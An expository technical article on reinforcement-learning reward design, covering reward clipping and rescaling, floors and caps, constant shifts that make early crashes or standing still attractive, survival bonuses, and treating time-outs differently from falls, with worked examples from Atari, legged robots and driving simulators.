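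*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in Pitfall. Its method first searches for high-scoring sequences of moves, then uses PPO to train a network to reproduce them reliably. The paper reports that clipped rewards made the second stage nearly impossible, because avoiding common small losses mattered far too much relative to collecting rare large gains. Ecoffet and colleagues instead multiplied rewards by 0.001, which keeps gains and losses in the same proportion as in the game. The example route then earns 2 − 0.02 = 1.98. The resulting agents averaged 59,494 points.

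Clipping was not the only obstacle in Pitfall, since the same paper's score table shows that the Pop-Art agent, which never clipped its rewards, still finished on −3. An agent that never finds a treasure learns only about mishaps, however the designer scales the rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues also treated Pitfall as a special case and kept clipping in general, because it helps games share training settings.

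### What replaced clipping

By 2021 most large Atari agents that learned from unclipped rewards used a different technique, according to Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*. It came from Tobias Pohlen and colleagues in 2018, and Agent57, the leading Atari agent in 2021, used it. The network learns a compressed version of each expected return $x$:

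$$h(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + \epsilon x,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. To update an estimate, the algorithm converts the compressed value of the next state back to points, adds the real reward, and compresses the total again. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, returns of 25 and 1,600 become about 4.1 and 39. The numbers are closer together, but the larger return is still larger. Clipping loses that order. In Bowling, one of Dann and Thangarajah's examples, it makes a strike look no better than knocking down a single pin.

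Neither Pop-Art nor compression works well when rewards grow greatly within one game. Dann and Thangarajah showed this with a game that starts as Pong and, once the player has scored 10 points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art never got much beyond the Pong phase, probably because the first large Atlantis rewards raised $\sigma$ so much that a point in Pong became almost zero after rescaling. The agent using compression made some progress. Both essentially failed at a version of Pong in which each further point the player scored doubled the later rewards.

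Dann and Thangarajah's solution clips the reward several times without losing any of it. They divide the number line into bands of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and record what fraction of each band the reward fills. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two bands and 87.5% of the third, since 1 + 2 + 0.875 × 4 = 6.5. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1 (or −1 and 0 for a loss), so the network learns from bounded numbers, and a weighted sum recovers the full return. An agent trained this way got much further in both constructed games.

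### Caps favour steady rewards and floors favour bursts

A clip never reverses the order of two single rewards, although it can make them equal. Reversals appear when the agent adds rewards over many steps or averages over chance outcomes. Two identities show what happens to the sum:

$$\min(r, c) = r - \max(r - c,\ 0), \qquad \max(r, 0) = r + \max(-r,\ 0).$$

A cap at $c$ removes any reward above $c$ from each step, while a floor at zero replaces negative rewards with zero. With a floor, the agent therefore maximises its true return plus the sum of the losses the floor cancels, and it can increase the second term by incurring more losses.

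Suppose one behaviour earns +2 and −2 on alternate steps and another earns +0.5 on every step. Before clipping, they average 0 and 0.5, so the steady behaviour is better. Clipping negative rewards to zero changes the alternating rewards to +2 and 0. The alternating behaviour then averages 1 and the steady one still averages 0.5, so the worse behaviour now scores higher.

A cap has the opposite bias, towards steady rewards over uneven ones. If one behaviour alternates between rewards of 3 and 0 and another earns a steady 1, the uneven behaviour has the higher average, 1.5 compared with 1. Capping the reward at 1 lowers the uneven behaviour's average to 0.5, so the steady behaviour then has the higher average.

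In mathematical terms, a floor is a convex function of the reward and a cap is a concave one. Jensen's inequality then gives the general result for any varying reward $R$, with $E$ for the average:

$$E[\max(R, 0)] \ge \max(E[R],\ 0), \qquad E[\min(R, c)] \le \min(E[R],\ c).$$

For a given average reward before clipping, variation can raise but never lower the expected clipped reward under a floor, and the reverse is true under a cap. A designer who sets the limits outside the range of rewards that actually occur leaves the objective unchanged.

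The speed reward in highway-env has a floor at 20 m/s and a cap at 30 m/s. A car that holds 20 m/s earns nothing, while one that averages 20 m/s by splitting its time equally between 15 and 25 m/s earns 0.1 per step. Near the cap, holding 30 m/s earns 0.4 per step, while splitting the time equally between 25 and 35 m/s earns 0.3. The reward therefore encourages steady driving on an open road but uneven driving in slow traffic, and it is hard to see why a designer would want uneven driving. The same arithmetic applies to a progress reward with a floor at zero, which does not penalise moving backwards.

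The Atari results fit this account. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the clipped agent's play in Time Pilot as safer and more homogeneous than the Pop-Art agent's, as one would expect when large gains are capped. Compression creates a weaker form of the same bias when outcomes depend on chance, because the network averages the compressed values. An even chance of 0 or 1,600 points is worth 800 on average, but the average of the compressed values corresponds to a guaranteed return of about 420.

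### The floor on the total in legged_gym

legged_gym sets a minimum of zero on the total reward at each step. A clumsy robot therefore has no reason to fall early to escape negative rewards, but penalties can't subtract more than the positive reward the robot received on the same step.

The robot in the earlier example, walking at 0.75 m/s under a command of 1 m/s, earns 1.18 per second if it hits nothing. Suppose the designer raises the collision penalty to 1 per contact, the weight in *CARO*, and keeps the floor:

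| Contacts on this step | Total without floor | Total with floor | Cost of the latest contact, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 | – |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −1.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.82 | 0 | 0 |

The second contact reduces the reward by less than a fifth of its nominal penalty, and further contacts on that step don't reduce it at all. Neither does any other kind of fault, so the robot could then double its torques or jerk its joints without lowering its reward further.

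With legged_gym's collision weight of 0.001, collisions alone would never reduce the total to zero, but other terms easily can. The penalty on vertical movement is 4 times the squared vertical speed, so it cancels the whole 1.18 at 0.54 m/s, a speed that a body in free fall reaches after dropping 1.5 centimetres. Clipping is therefore likely to take effect during a stumble, when the knees are most likely to hit something and a collision penalty would be most useful.

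With the floor, a robot can also earn more by concentrating its penalties in fewer steps. For example, two gaits might both follow the command perfectly and earn 1.5 per second for it. A smooth gait has penalties of 1.2 per second on every step, so it earns 0.3. A jerky gait has penalties of 0.2 on half its steps and 3.0 on the other half. Its average penalty is 1.6, so without the floor it would earn −0.1. With the floor, it earns 1.3 on the good steps and 0 on the bad ones, an average of 0.65, which is more than twice what the smooth gait earns.

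Clipping at zero doesn't affect a robot whose total reward stays above zero on every step, and a well-trained robot on flat ground may seldom go below it. The distortion should be greatest early in training, on difficult terrain, and after a designer has increased the penalties to improve the gait. Larger penalties push the total below zero on more steps, and any penalty below zero has no effect, so the increase can fail to improve the gait.

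### Saturating terms

The exponential tracking term, $\exp(-\text{error}^2/\sigma^2)$, behaves like a smooth clip. Here $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. With legged_gym's value of $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the term changes fastest at an error of 0.35 m/s. Reducing the error by 0.1 m/s from there raises the term by about 0.17, compared with 0.02 from an error of 1 m/s.

The curve is concave for errors smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, the point of fastest change, and convex for larger ones. Close to the target, a steady speed therefore earns more than a varying one with the same average. Under a command of 1 m/s, a steady 0.9 m/s earns 0.96, while alternating between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s earns 0.93 on average. Further out, moving in bursts can earn more. A steady 0.5 m/s earns 0.37, while spending half the time at 1 m/s and half standing still earns 0.51 on average. A robot that cannot sustain the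 commanded speed therefore earns more by alternating between that speed and rest than by walking steadily at half speed.

This shape can also leave the agent little incentive to make slow, careful progress. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, humanoid robots learning from scratch on stepping stones and narrow beams tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With exponential tracking alone, they never got across.

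The weights in *Light-Loco-Parkour* suggest why. Its reward gives up to 2 for matching the commanded speed, 2 for matching the commanded turn rate and 1.1 for staying upright. If the command is 1 m/s straight ahead and the tracking curve is as wide as legged_gym's, a robot standing still before the obstacle earns about 3.14 per step. A robot crossing it at 0.3 m/s earns 3.38, only 8% more, and risks falling and losing all further reward.

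The usual remedy is a reward for getting closer to a goal position, but this robot could not use one because it does not track its own position. The designers instead added an indicator term that gives a bonus of 1.5 whenever the robot's forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. With this bonus, crossing at 0.3 m/s earns 4.88, 55% more than standing still. The wide band lets the robot slow down to climb, and the exponential term still rewards it for speeding up on open ground. The finished system crossed stepping stones and beams in 99.9% of simulated trials, but the study's ablation experiments did not remove the bonus, so they do not measure how much it contributed.

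A designer can also avoid the flat stretch altogether. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a tracking reward equal to the commanded speed minus the absolute errors in speed and turn rate. Under a command of 1 m/s, speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s adds 0.1 to the reward, as does speeding up from 0.9 to 1.0 m/s. However, the term has no lower limit, so a robot that spins or slides wildly can receive a very large negative reward.

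### Why clipping can help learning

Large rewards are a problem because the size of a network's updates usually grows with the size of the returns. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured this on their 57 games using the typical size of the gradient, which determines each update. Without clipping or Pop-Art, typical gradient sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so any single step size would make updates far too large in some games or far too small in others. Clipping reduced the range to a factor of just under 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100.

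Reward scale affects learning even in tiny problems. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple agent to walk along a chain of nine positions, then multiplied all its rewards by a constant. This cannot change which behaviour is best, yet the agent did much worse when the scale of the rewards was far above or below 1. Pop-Art made the agent far less sensitive to reward scale. In their view, clipping changes the objective radically but can simplify learning, and it gives good results when the clipped reward is a good proxy for the real one.

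They also moved two complete agents from Atari to 28 simulated control tasks without retuning. An agent with Pop-Art and several other adaptive parts did much better than one with clipping and the usual Atari settings. This is little evidence about clipping itself, because the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where rewards generally already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping at −1 and 1 would rarely have changed them.

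More direct evidence for robots comes from Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*. They used PPO to train two simulated machines. The Pendubot is a two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint, which must swing upright and balance. The Franka is a seven-joint arm that must reach a target posture and hold it. The reward for each was

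$$r = r_0 - \beta \min(\text{sum of squared joint speeds},\ c),$$

where $r_0$ depends only on position. They compared $c = 4$ with no cap at all, and left $r_0$ as it was. For the Pendubot, $r_0$ ranges from 1 when upright to −11 when hanging straight down. A single joint turning at 20 radians per second would add a penalty of 400 without the cap when $\beta = 1$, and 4 with it.

Such extremes are hard on PPO's critic, which learns by minimising the squared error of its predicted returns. One prediction that is off by 1,000 counts as much as a million predictions that are off by 1, so a few violent movements can dominate training. The results for one training run of each kind were:

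| Machine | Speed penalty | Longest time held at target | Size of the lowest return | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | None ($\beta = 0$) | 6.87 s | 910 | 320 |
| Pendubot | Uncapped ($\beta = 1$) | 0.018 s | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | Capped ($\beta = 1$) | 5.72 s | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Franka | None ($\beta = 0$) | 14.58 s | 69 | 0.5 |
| Franka | Uncapped ($\beta = 1$) | 0.008 s | 1,910 | 1,090 |
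| Franka | Capped ($\beta = 1$) | 9.46 s | 187 | 149 |

Adding the cap produced working controllers in two cases that had failed completely without it. The table reports single runs, but Zhang and colleagues also varied $\beta$ with five runs per setting, and the cap again restored much of the performance at $\beta = 1$. At small weights, where the uncapped reward already worked, the cap did not reduce performance.

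For the Pendubot, the explanation through the critic is convincing, since the critic's error fell by a factor of about 25,000. It is less convincing for the Franka, because the arm's returns also became much smaller with the cap, and the critic's typical error rose from about 4% to 12% of their average size. The cap may also have helped the Franka by changing which behaviour earns the most reward. Once the squared speeds add up to 4, moving faster adds no further penalty, so a quick movement to the target is penalised much less. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect on learning.

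Both machines did even better with no speed penalty. An agent that swings past its target loses position reward on later steps, so it already has a reason to brake. This works only if the reward covers every joint. When Zhang and colleagues specified only the position and orientation of the Franka's hand, the arm reached the target but kept moving its other joints, and its joint speeds were low enough on only 9% of steps. A speed penalty with a weight of 0.001 raised that to 78%, and the arm then held its target for 15.1 seconds on average. A cap can therefore make a much too large penalty workable, but reducing the penalty's weight or removing it may be better.

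### A penalty that can turn into a reward

Clipping a term can also stop it from changing sign. Walking rewards often penalise mechanical work to encourage gaits that use little energy. The power at a joint, its torque times its speed, is positive when the motor drives the joint and negative when it brakes. If the reward subtracts unclipped power, braking earns a positive reward.

Braking to collect reward would gain a real robot little on flat ground, because its motors first have to put in the energy that they later absorb. But simulators only approximate contact, and may push a foot out of the ground with more energy than it had on the way in. A simulated robot could then collect reward by braking against this extra energy. Agarwal and colleagues penalise the absolute value of the work so that the robot cannot learn to exploit errors in the contact simulation. Their appendix does not describe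 a robot doing this, and the change may have been a precaution.

The power penalty takes the absolute value of joint power and has a weight of 0.0001, so a joint that brakes at 100 watts receives −0.01. Subtracting signed power, which is negative during braking, would give 0.01, and clipping power at zero first would give 0. The absolute value therefore also discourages ordinary braking, such as when walking down stairs, which clipping would not penalise.

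The formula adds up the joints' power before taking the absolute value. If one joint drives at 100 watts while another brakes at 100 watts, the sum is zero and the robot receives no power penalty. Taking the absolute value at each joint before adding would penalise it for 200 watts.

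## Why would an agent crash early, fall early or refuse to move?

An agent that can end its own episode controls how many rewards it collects. If most of those rewards are negative, it may do best to crash immediately. If it gets a reward just for staying upright, it may do best never to take a risky step.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, and the designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward on each of them. The new return is

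$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (r_t + c) = G + c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

or $G + cT$ without discounting. If every episode has the same length, all returns rise by the same amount and the best behaviour stays the best. If the agent's behaviour affects $T$, a positive constant pays it for lasting longer, and a negative constant charges it for every extra step.

For example, a robot might earn a total reward of 12 by diving forwards and falling after 20 steps, or 10 by shuffling along for 100 steps. Without discounting, the dive is better. Adding 0.1 to the reward at each step raises the dive's total to 14 and the shuffle's to 20, so the shuffle becomes better. Subtracting 0.1 instead lowers the original totals to 10 for the dive and 0 for the shuffle.

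Researchers often state the opposite rule. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), for example, states that a constant shift does not change the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. This is correct if no action can end the episode. It would also be correct if the constant kept arriving after a crash, but a crashed agent in effect receives zero on every later step, and a shift normally leaves those zeros unchanged. If a designer adds $c$ to each ordinary step and $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the terminating one, every return rises by exactly $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking of behaviours stays the same.

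Adding a constant to the reward can affect learning even when the best policy stays the same. A neural network usually starts out predicting returns near zero. If the constant is positive, the actions the agent has already tried look better than the ones it hasn't, so it explores less. A negative constant makes it explore more.

Training algorithms normally set the value of everything after termination to zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that, at least if the task is thought of as continuing, zero is too low when all rewards are positive and too high when they are all negative. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes how termination can also break the guarantee behind potential-based shaping when episodes end in states with arbitrary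 potentials.

*DERAIL* (2020) shows the effect in a pair of test tasks with three states. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. One task gives a reward of +1 on every step and the other −1. With a limit of 10 steps, the reward for staying totals 10 in the first task and −10 in the second, while leaving at once gives 1 or −1. The agent therefore does best by staying in the first task and leaving at once in the second.

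*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tests the same effect on agents that learn by imitating an expert. One network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for resembling the expert. The designer chooses the formula that turns the network's output into a reward, which can be always positive, always negative or a mixture. With always-positive rewards, the agents failed every task and every episode ran to the time limit, since finishing the task would have stopped the rewards. Always-negative rewards worked well in two tasks where only success ended the episode. In a task with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than mixed-sign rewards, because the agents often ended the episode without succeeding.

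### When a crash costs less than driving on

How large must a crash penalty be to deter an agent that is losing reward? Let $r$ be the average reward per step if the agent carries on, and $P$ the penalty for a crash that ends the episode. Carrying on indefinitely is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, while crashing now is worth $-P$. Crashing therefore pays whenever

$$P < \frac{-r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $r = -0.5$ per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return from continuing indefinitely is −50, so the crash penalty must exceed 50 to make continuing better than crashing. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it must exceed 500. If only $N$ steps remain, these thresholds are multiplied by $1-\gamma^N$. If $r$ is positive, continuing is always better, even with no crash penalty.

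The penalty needed to deter crashing also falls as the agent improves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a competent driver that averages −0.05 per step has an expected return of −5 if it keeps driving, so a penalty of 10 deters it. An untrained agent that averages −0.5 per step has an expected return of −50, so it does better to crash, and it may settle on crashing before it learns to drive well.

*Reward Redesign*, a small project's own write-up, describes a case of this kind. The project trained a car in the traffic simulator SUMO to smooth traffic on a ring road. Every term in the reward was a penalty: one for the squared differences between the cars' speeds and a target of 15 m/s, one for the squared error in the trained car's gap to the car ahead (clipped at 20 metres), and one for the trained car's acceleration.

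SUMO's built-in collision avoidance was on at first and overrode the agent's command on 99.1% of steps. The agent had learned to accelerate constantly and rely on the simulator to brake. The project then switched the collision avoidance off and added an emergency brake and a crash penalty of 1. The agent collided under this design and under a second one that filtered out unsafe accelerations.

The write-up traces the collisions to the reward. The car lost about 0.5 per step, and a full episode lasted 5,000 steps, so a crash at step 100 avoided about 2,450 in undiscounted losses. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would avoid only about 50, still far more than the crash penalty of 1.

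The proposed repair turns the penalties into a non-negative reward. If $J$ is the total cost on a step and $J_{\max}$ is the largest cost possible, the new reward is

$$r = \frac{\max(J_{\max} - J,\ 0)}{J_{\max}},$$

and a collision earns 0. For four vehicles, $J_{\max}$ is 875.9. The old reward of −0.5 corresponds to $J = 50$, which now earns 0.94. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that drives this badly for ever can look forward to a return of 94, and it loses all of it by crashing. As long as $J$ stays within its maximum, the new reward is just the old one multiplied by a constant and shifted up by 1. By the supposed rule that shifts don't matter, the repair should have done nothing.

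The shift also has a drawback. Halving $J$ from 50 to 25 used to halve the car's losses, but now it raises the reward only from 0.94 to 0.97. The write-up reports that the filter on unsafe accelerations works with the new reward, but gives no collision counts.

The project took the idea from a reward function in Flow, a library for training traffic controllers. Flow's function measures how far the vehicles' speeds are from a target, subtracts that from the largest allowable deviation, and sets a floor at zero. Its developers chose this form so that the reward "naturally" punishes an early end to the episode. In the version that *Reward Redesign* reproduces, the reward is 1 when all cars are at the target speed, 0.5 when all are at half that speed, and 0 after a collision. It is also 0 in a complete traffic jam, so an agent stuck in one would lose only the chance that traffic moves again if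 it crashed.

The floor on legged_gym's total reward likewise removes the incentive to fall early. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) similarly requires non-negative reward terms because its method of enforcing constraints through termination would otherwise weaken the penalties.

### Termination can remove one trap and add another

Ending an episode after a fall prevents the agent from spending most of its early training struggling on the ground and from learning to stay there.

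*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows both the benefit and the danger on a simulated pendulum that a motor must balance upright. The controller sets the motor's torque by multiplying the pendulum's angle by a single number, $\theta$. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. Because the controller has only one parameter, the paper can plot the average penalty against $\theta$.

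The best controller has $\theta \approx -0.1$, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright with just enough torque to overcome gravity. Near $\theta = 0$ there is a false optimum, a controller that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. It saves effort by letting the pendulum hang down, much as a humanoid could by resting on the ground.

Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians, about 115 degrees. The pendulum could no longer reach the hanging position, so the earlier false optimum disappeared. But a new one appeared at $\theta = 0.5$, where the motor throws the pendulum over as fast as it can, which ends the episode and stops the costs. A termination penalty or a survival bonus reduced the problem.

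Another remedy was to replace the costs with exponential rewards, which are always positive. Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend combining these with termination, because the designer then has no penalty or bonus to tune. In their pendulum tests, however, the optimiser made slower progress with exponential rewards than with squared costs.

### How rescaling changes the price of a crash in highway-env

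The developers of highway-env say they can rescale rewards because a shift leaves the best policy unchanged, but they also forbid negative rewards because these may encourage early crashes. If shifting rewards never changed the best policy, making them negative could not make crashing attractive.

An example with the default settings shows how much the shift matters. A fast car drives at 30 m/s in the right-hand lane and has a chance $p$ of crashing on each step. A cautious car drives at 20 m/s, the lowest speed in the rewarded range, in the left-hand lane and never crashes. Both have up to 40 steps, one per second, and later rewards are not discounted.

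Before rescaling, the fast car earns 0.5 on a safe step. The code, which the Farama Foundation maintains, still pays the speed and lane terms on the step of a crash, so that step earns $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The average per step is $0.5 - p$. After rescaling, a safe step earns 1 and a crash step 0.33, for an average of $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}p$. The expected number of steps is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{40}}{p},$$

and multiplying by it gives the expected return. The cautious car earns 0 per step before rescaling and 0.67 after.

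| Behaviour | Chance of a crash within 40 steps | Return before rescaling | Return after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious car | 0% | 0 | 26.7 |
| Fast car, $p$ = 0 | 0% | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Fast car, $p$ = 1% | 33% | 16.2 | 32.9 |
| Fast car, $p$ = 2% | 55% | 13.3 | 27.3 |
| Fast car, $p$ = 5% | 87% | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| Fast car, $p$ = 10% | 99% | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| Fast car, $p$ = 50% | almost 100% | 0 | 1.3 |

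With the raw reward, fast driving earns more than cautious driving up to a crash chance of 50% per step, at which point the car lasts two seconds on average. After rescaling, it earns more only up to about 2.1%, because the shift adds 0.67 to the reward at every step. The cautious car receives this addition 40 times, while the fast car stops receiving it when it crashes.

Even the stricter limit is far from safe, because a car with a 2.1% chance of crashing each second crashes in more than half of its 40-second drives.

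With the default weights, the raw reward is negative only on the step of a crash, so the agent has no reason to crash early to avoid further losses, which is the problem the developers wanted to prevent. Rescaling the reward instead makes a crash worse for the agent. A single setting in the highway-env configuration turns rescaling on or off, and a user who turns it off to see the raw numbers also raises the acceptable crash risk more than twentyfold.

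### Survival bonuses

Survival bonuses deliberately shift the reward upwards and remain common. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human motion, gives a bonus on every step to discourage early termination and to offset the penalties so that the total stays positive. The humanoid in *TAGA* (2026) has an "alive" indicator with a weight of 3. In *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), the bonus keeps the robot from seeking early termination at the beginning of training, when it cannot yet get much reward from the task.

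The larger the bonus, the more a robot has to lose by trying to walk. Let $S$ be the return from standing still for good. Suppose walking adds $g$ to the reward per step but brings a chance $p$ of falling on each step, and the step of the fall no longer pays what standing would have paid. Walking is then worth the risk only if

$$g > pS.$$

A bonus of $b$ per step makes standing still worth $S = b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gain of 1 per step from walking, a bonus of 1 makes walking better than standing still if the robot falls less than once in 100 steps. With a bonus of 5, it must fall less than once in 500 steps. A robot that is just learning to walk might fall once in 200 steps, so it should keep practising with the smaller bonus and stand still with the larger one. Without a bonus, standing still is worth nothing, so any progress is better.

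Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. They trained it with TD3, using a discount factor of 0.99, and averaged the results over ten runs. To compare the walkers fairly, they left the bonus out of the test scores. The walkers trained with a bonus of 1 did clearly best. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward. With no bonus, it tended to fall forwards, presumably because falling immediately gains some forward progress.

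A walker that could walk reliably would earn more reward than one that stands still or dives, whichever bonus it received. Reda and colleagues describe standing and diving as local optima. The bonus matters because it determines which behaviour earns the most reward while the walker still falls often.

The way the agent controls its joints can make standing still even easier to learn. In most of these tasks the agent chooses torques, but Reda and colleagues also let it choose target joint angles. Holding those angles constant is enough to keep a standing pose and collect the bonus, and the two-legged walker was the most prone to getting stuck doing this. To counter this, the researchers started training from a wider range of postures and returned to the normal starting posture once the agent had learned a basic gait.

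The best-known case of standing still is the humanoid in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test tasks. It earned a bonus of 5 on every step until it fell, for up to 1,000 steps. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) points out that a humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. Other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success. Standing still passes the first and comes close to the second, so Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

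The training method changes the controller's parameters at random, runs whole episodes, and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored better. With the bonus, it found controllers that made the simulated bodies stand still for 1,000 steps.

In the current version of the task, forward speed earns 1.25 per step for each metre per second, so a humanoid walking at 1 m/s earns 6.25 per step, including the bonus of 5. It must walk for 800 steps to match the 5,000 it would earn by standing. A promising gait that ends in a fall after 300 steps scores only 1,875. Without the bonus, the same attempt would score 375, compared with roughly zero for standing.

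Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the evaluation. Their best humanoid controllers then averaged more than 11,500.

This seems to conflict with the finding that walkers need a bonus. Mania and colleagues suggest that designers included the bonus to help agents whose actions are partly random. Such agents move constantly, so they are less likely to get stuck in a motionless pose. The method Mania and colleagues use adds noise to the controller's parameters, then runs each controller without further noise. The two studies also used different simulators, and only one varied the size of the bonus, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the algorithm.

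A humanoid that stands motionless for a full episode still earns a healthy reward of 5,000 in Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the documentation for this version, lists a default healthy reward of 5 per step and a limit of 1,000 steps. The humanoid counts as healthy while its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high. The penalty for effort is at most about 0.27 per step, so it reduces the total only slightly.

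A robot can refuse to move even when its reward has no explicit survival bonus, because any reward for standing still has the same effect. In the example given earlier, the humanoid in *Light-Loco-Parkour* earned about 3.14 per step standing in front of an obstacle and 3.38 crossing it slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still would be worth 314 in total, so the extra 0.24 per step from crossing justifies a fall risk of only 0.08% per step. The added bonus for forward speed raises the gain to 1.74 and the acceptable risk to about 0.55%.

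### What the last step pays

Designers also have to decide what reward the agent receives on the step that ends its episode. Until version 5, Gymnasium's humanoid received its bonus of 5 even on an unhealthy step, including the one on which it fell. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports faster learning after the developers corrected this.

In an episode of up to 1,000 steps, a bonus on the last step hardly matters for a skilled humanoid, since a fall also forfeits hundreds in future reward. An untrained humanoid that will fall within a few steps anyway has little future reward to lose, so the bonus hides much of the difference in reward between falling now and falling slightly later.

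In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a backup controller that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region. The reward on the step when a robot falls differs across three tasks. HalfCheetah (a two-legged running body) receives −1, the four-legged Go1 receives 0, and the four-legged Ant still receives its survival bonus.

Suppose a robot is expected to receive a reward of 1 per step forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Its expected discounted return is about 100, so changing the reward on the step when it falls from +1 to −1 increases the loss from falling by only about 2%. If the robot is expected to last only five more steps, the same change equals about 40% of its expected return.

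Daneshmand and colleagues also counted falls directly, excluding time-outs. Their method had 21 to 255 times fewer falls in training than ordinary PPO, depending on the robot. Fall counts are easier to compare across tasks than returns, because a return mixes the falls with whatever reward the task gives on the last step.

The reward on the last step also matters in driving. MetaDrive replaces the whole reward on the step of a crash, while highway-env still includes the speed and lane rewards. If highway-env gave the fast car only −1 on that step, its break-even crash chance before rescaling would fall from 50% to 33%. After rescaling, it would stay at about 2.1%, because nearly all of the loss from a crash would be future reward.

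Some rewards have no crash penalty. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.two_way_env*, where the agent drives on a two-way road, the reward consists of a speed term and a lane term. A crash ends the episode, so the only deterrent is the loss of future reward. That loss is large for a car driving fast but zero for one that would otherwise keep crawling in the right-hand lane.

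### Waiting until the last moment

Discounting can make a robot stand still even without any reward for doing so. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained the four-legged ANYmal to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away within 6 seconds. The reward for reaching the target came only in the last second and did not depend on the route or the speed. Penalties for torques, collisions, sudden changes of action and hard footfalls applied throughout.

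This design gave the robot much more freedom than an instruction to keep a constant speed. In simulation it reliably crossed gaps of up to 1.2 metres, compared with 0.15 metres for a robot trained to follow a commanded velocity. But the robot also learned to stand still until the last moment and then sprint to the target.

Penalties are larger when the robot walks than when it stands still, and later penalties count for less. With legged_gym's discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps per second, waiting for four seconds multiplies the later penalties by $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. Suppose a calm walk at the start incurs penalties of 1, and a frantic run four seconds later incurs 5. Discounting reduces the run's penalties to 0.67. The reward at the target arrives at the same time either way, so the robot does better by waiting and then running, although the calm walk would be better without discounting.

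Rudin and colleagues responded by adding a stalling penalty. The robot loses 1 (before weighting) on every time step in which it moves slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 metres from the target. It can still wait at the target or use all the available time to walk there. Like other indicator terms, the penalty depends only on whether a threshold is crossed, so a robot could in principle avoid it by pacing about at 0.11 m/s, though the researchers do not report this happening.

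### Why a time-out is not a fall

Simulated episodes usually have a time limit, so that the agent practises in many situations. Training should treat future rewards as lost after a fall but not after a time-out, as training for the first ANYmal robots did.

PPO's critic and similar networks learn from targets that combine the reward just received with a prediction of what comes next. Reda and colleagues write the target used by TD3 as

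$$y = r + \gamma\, I\, Q(s'),$$

where $Q(s')$ is the predicted return from the next state $s'$. The indicator $I$ should be 0 after a fall and 1 otherwise, including at a time-out. Researchers use the term bootstrapping for keeping the prediction at a time-out.

Treating a time-out as a fall gives the critic contradictory targets. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and never falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every step should have a value of 100. If a time-out counts as termination, the last step has a value of 1, and the tenth-from-last step about 9.6. The values average 90 over a 1,000-step episode, but only 18 over a 40-step episode.

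The critic could learn these differences if its input included the time left. In their earlier ANYmal study, Rudin and colleagues left elapsed time out of the robot's observations, so a stride in mid-episode looked the same to the critic as one just before the time limit. It could therefore learn to predict falls but not time-outs. They noted that the Gym interface of the time did not distinguish falls from time-outs, and that a popular training library ignored the difference. The current versions of Gymnasium's humanoid and of highway-env report termination and time-outs separately.

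In Reda and colleagues' TD3 experiments, bootstrapping at time-outs significantly improved performance, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more easily.

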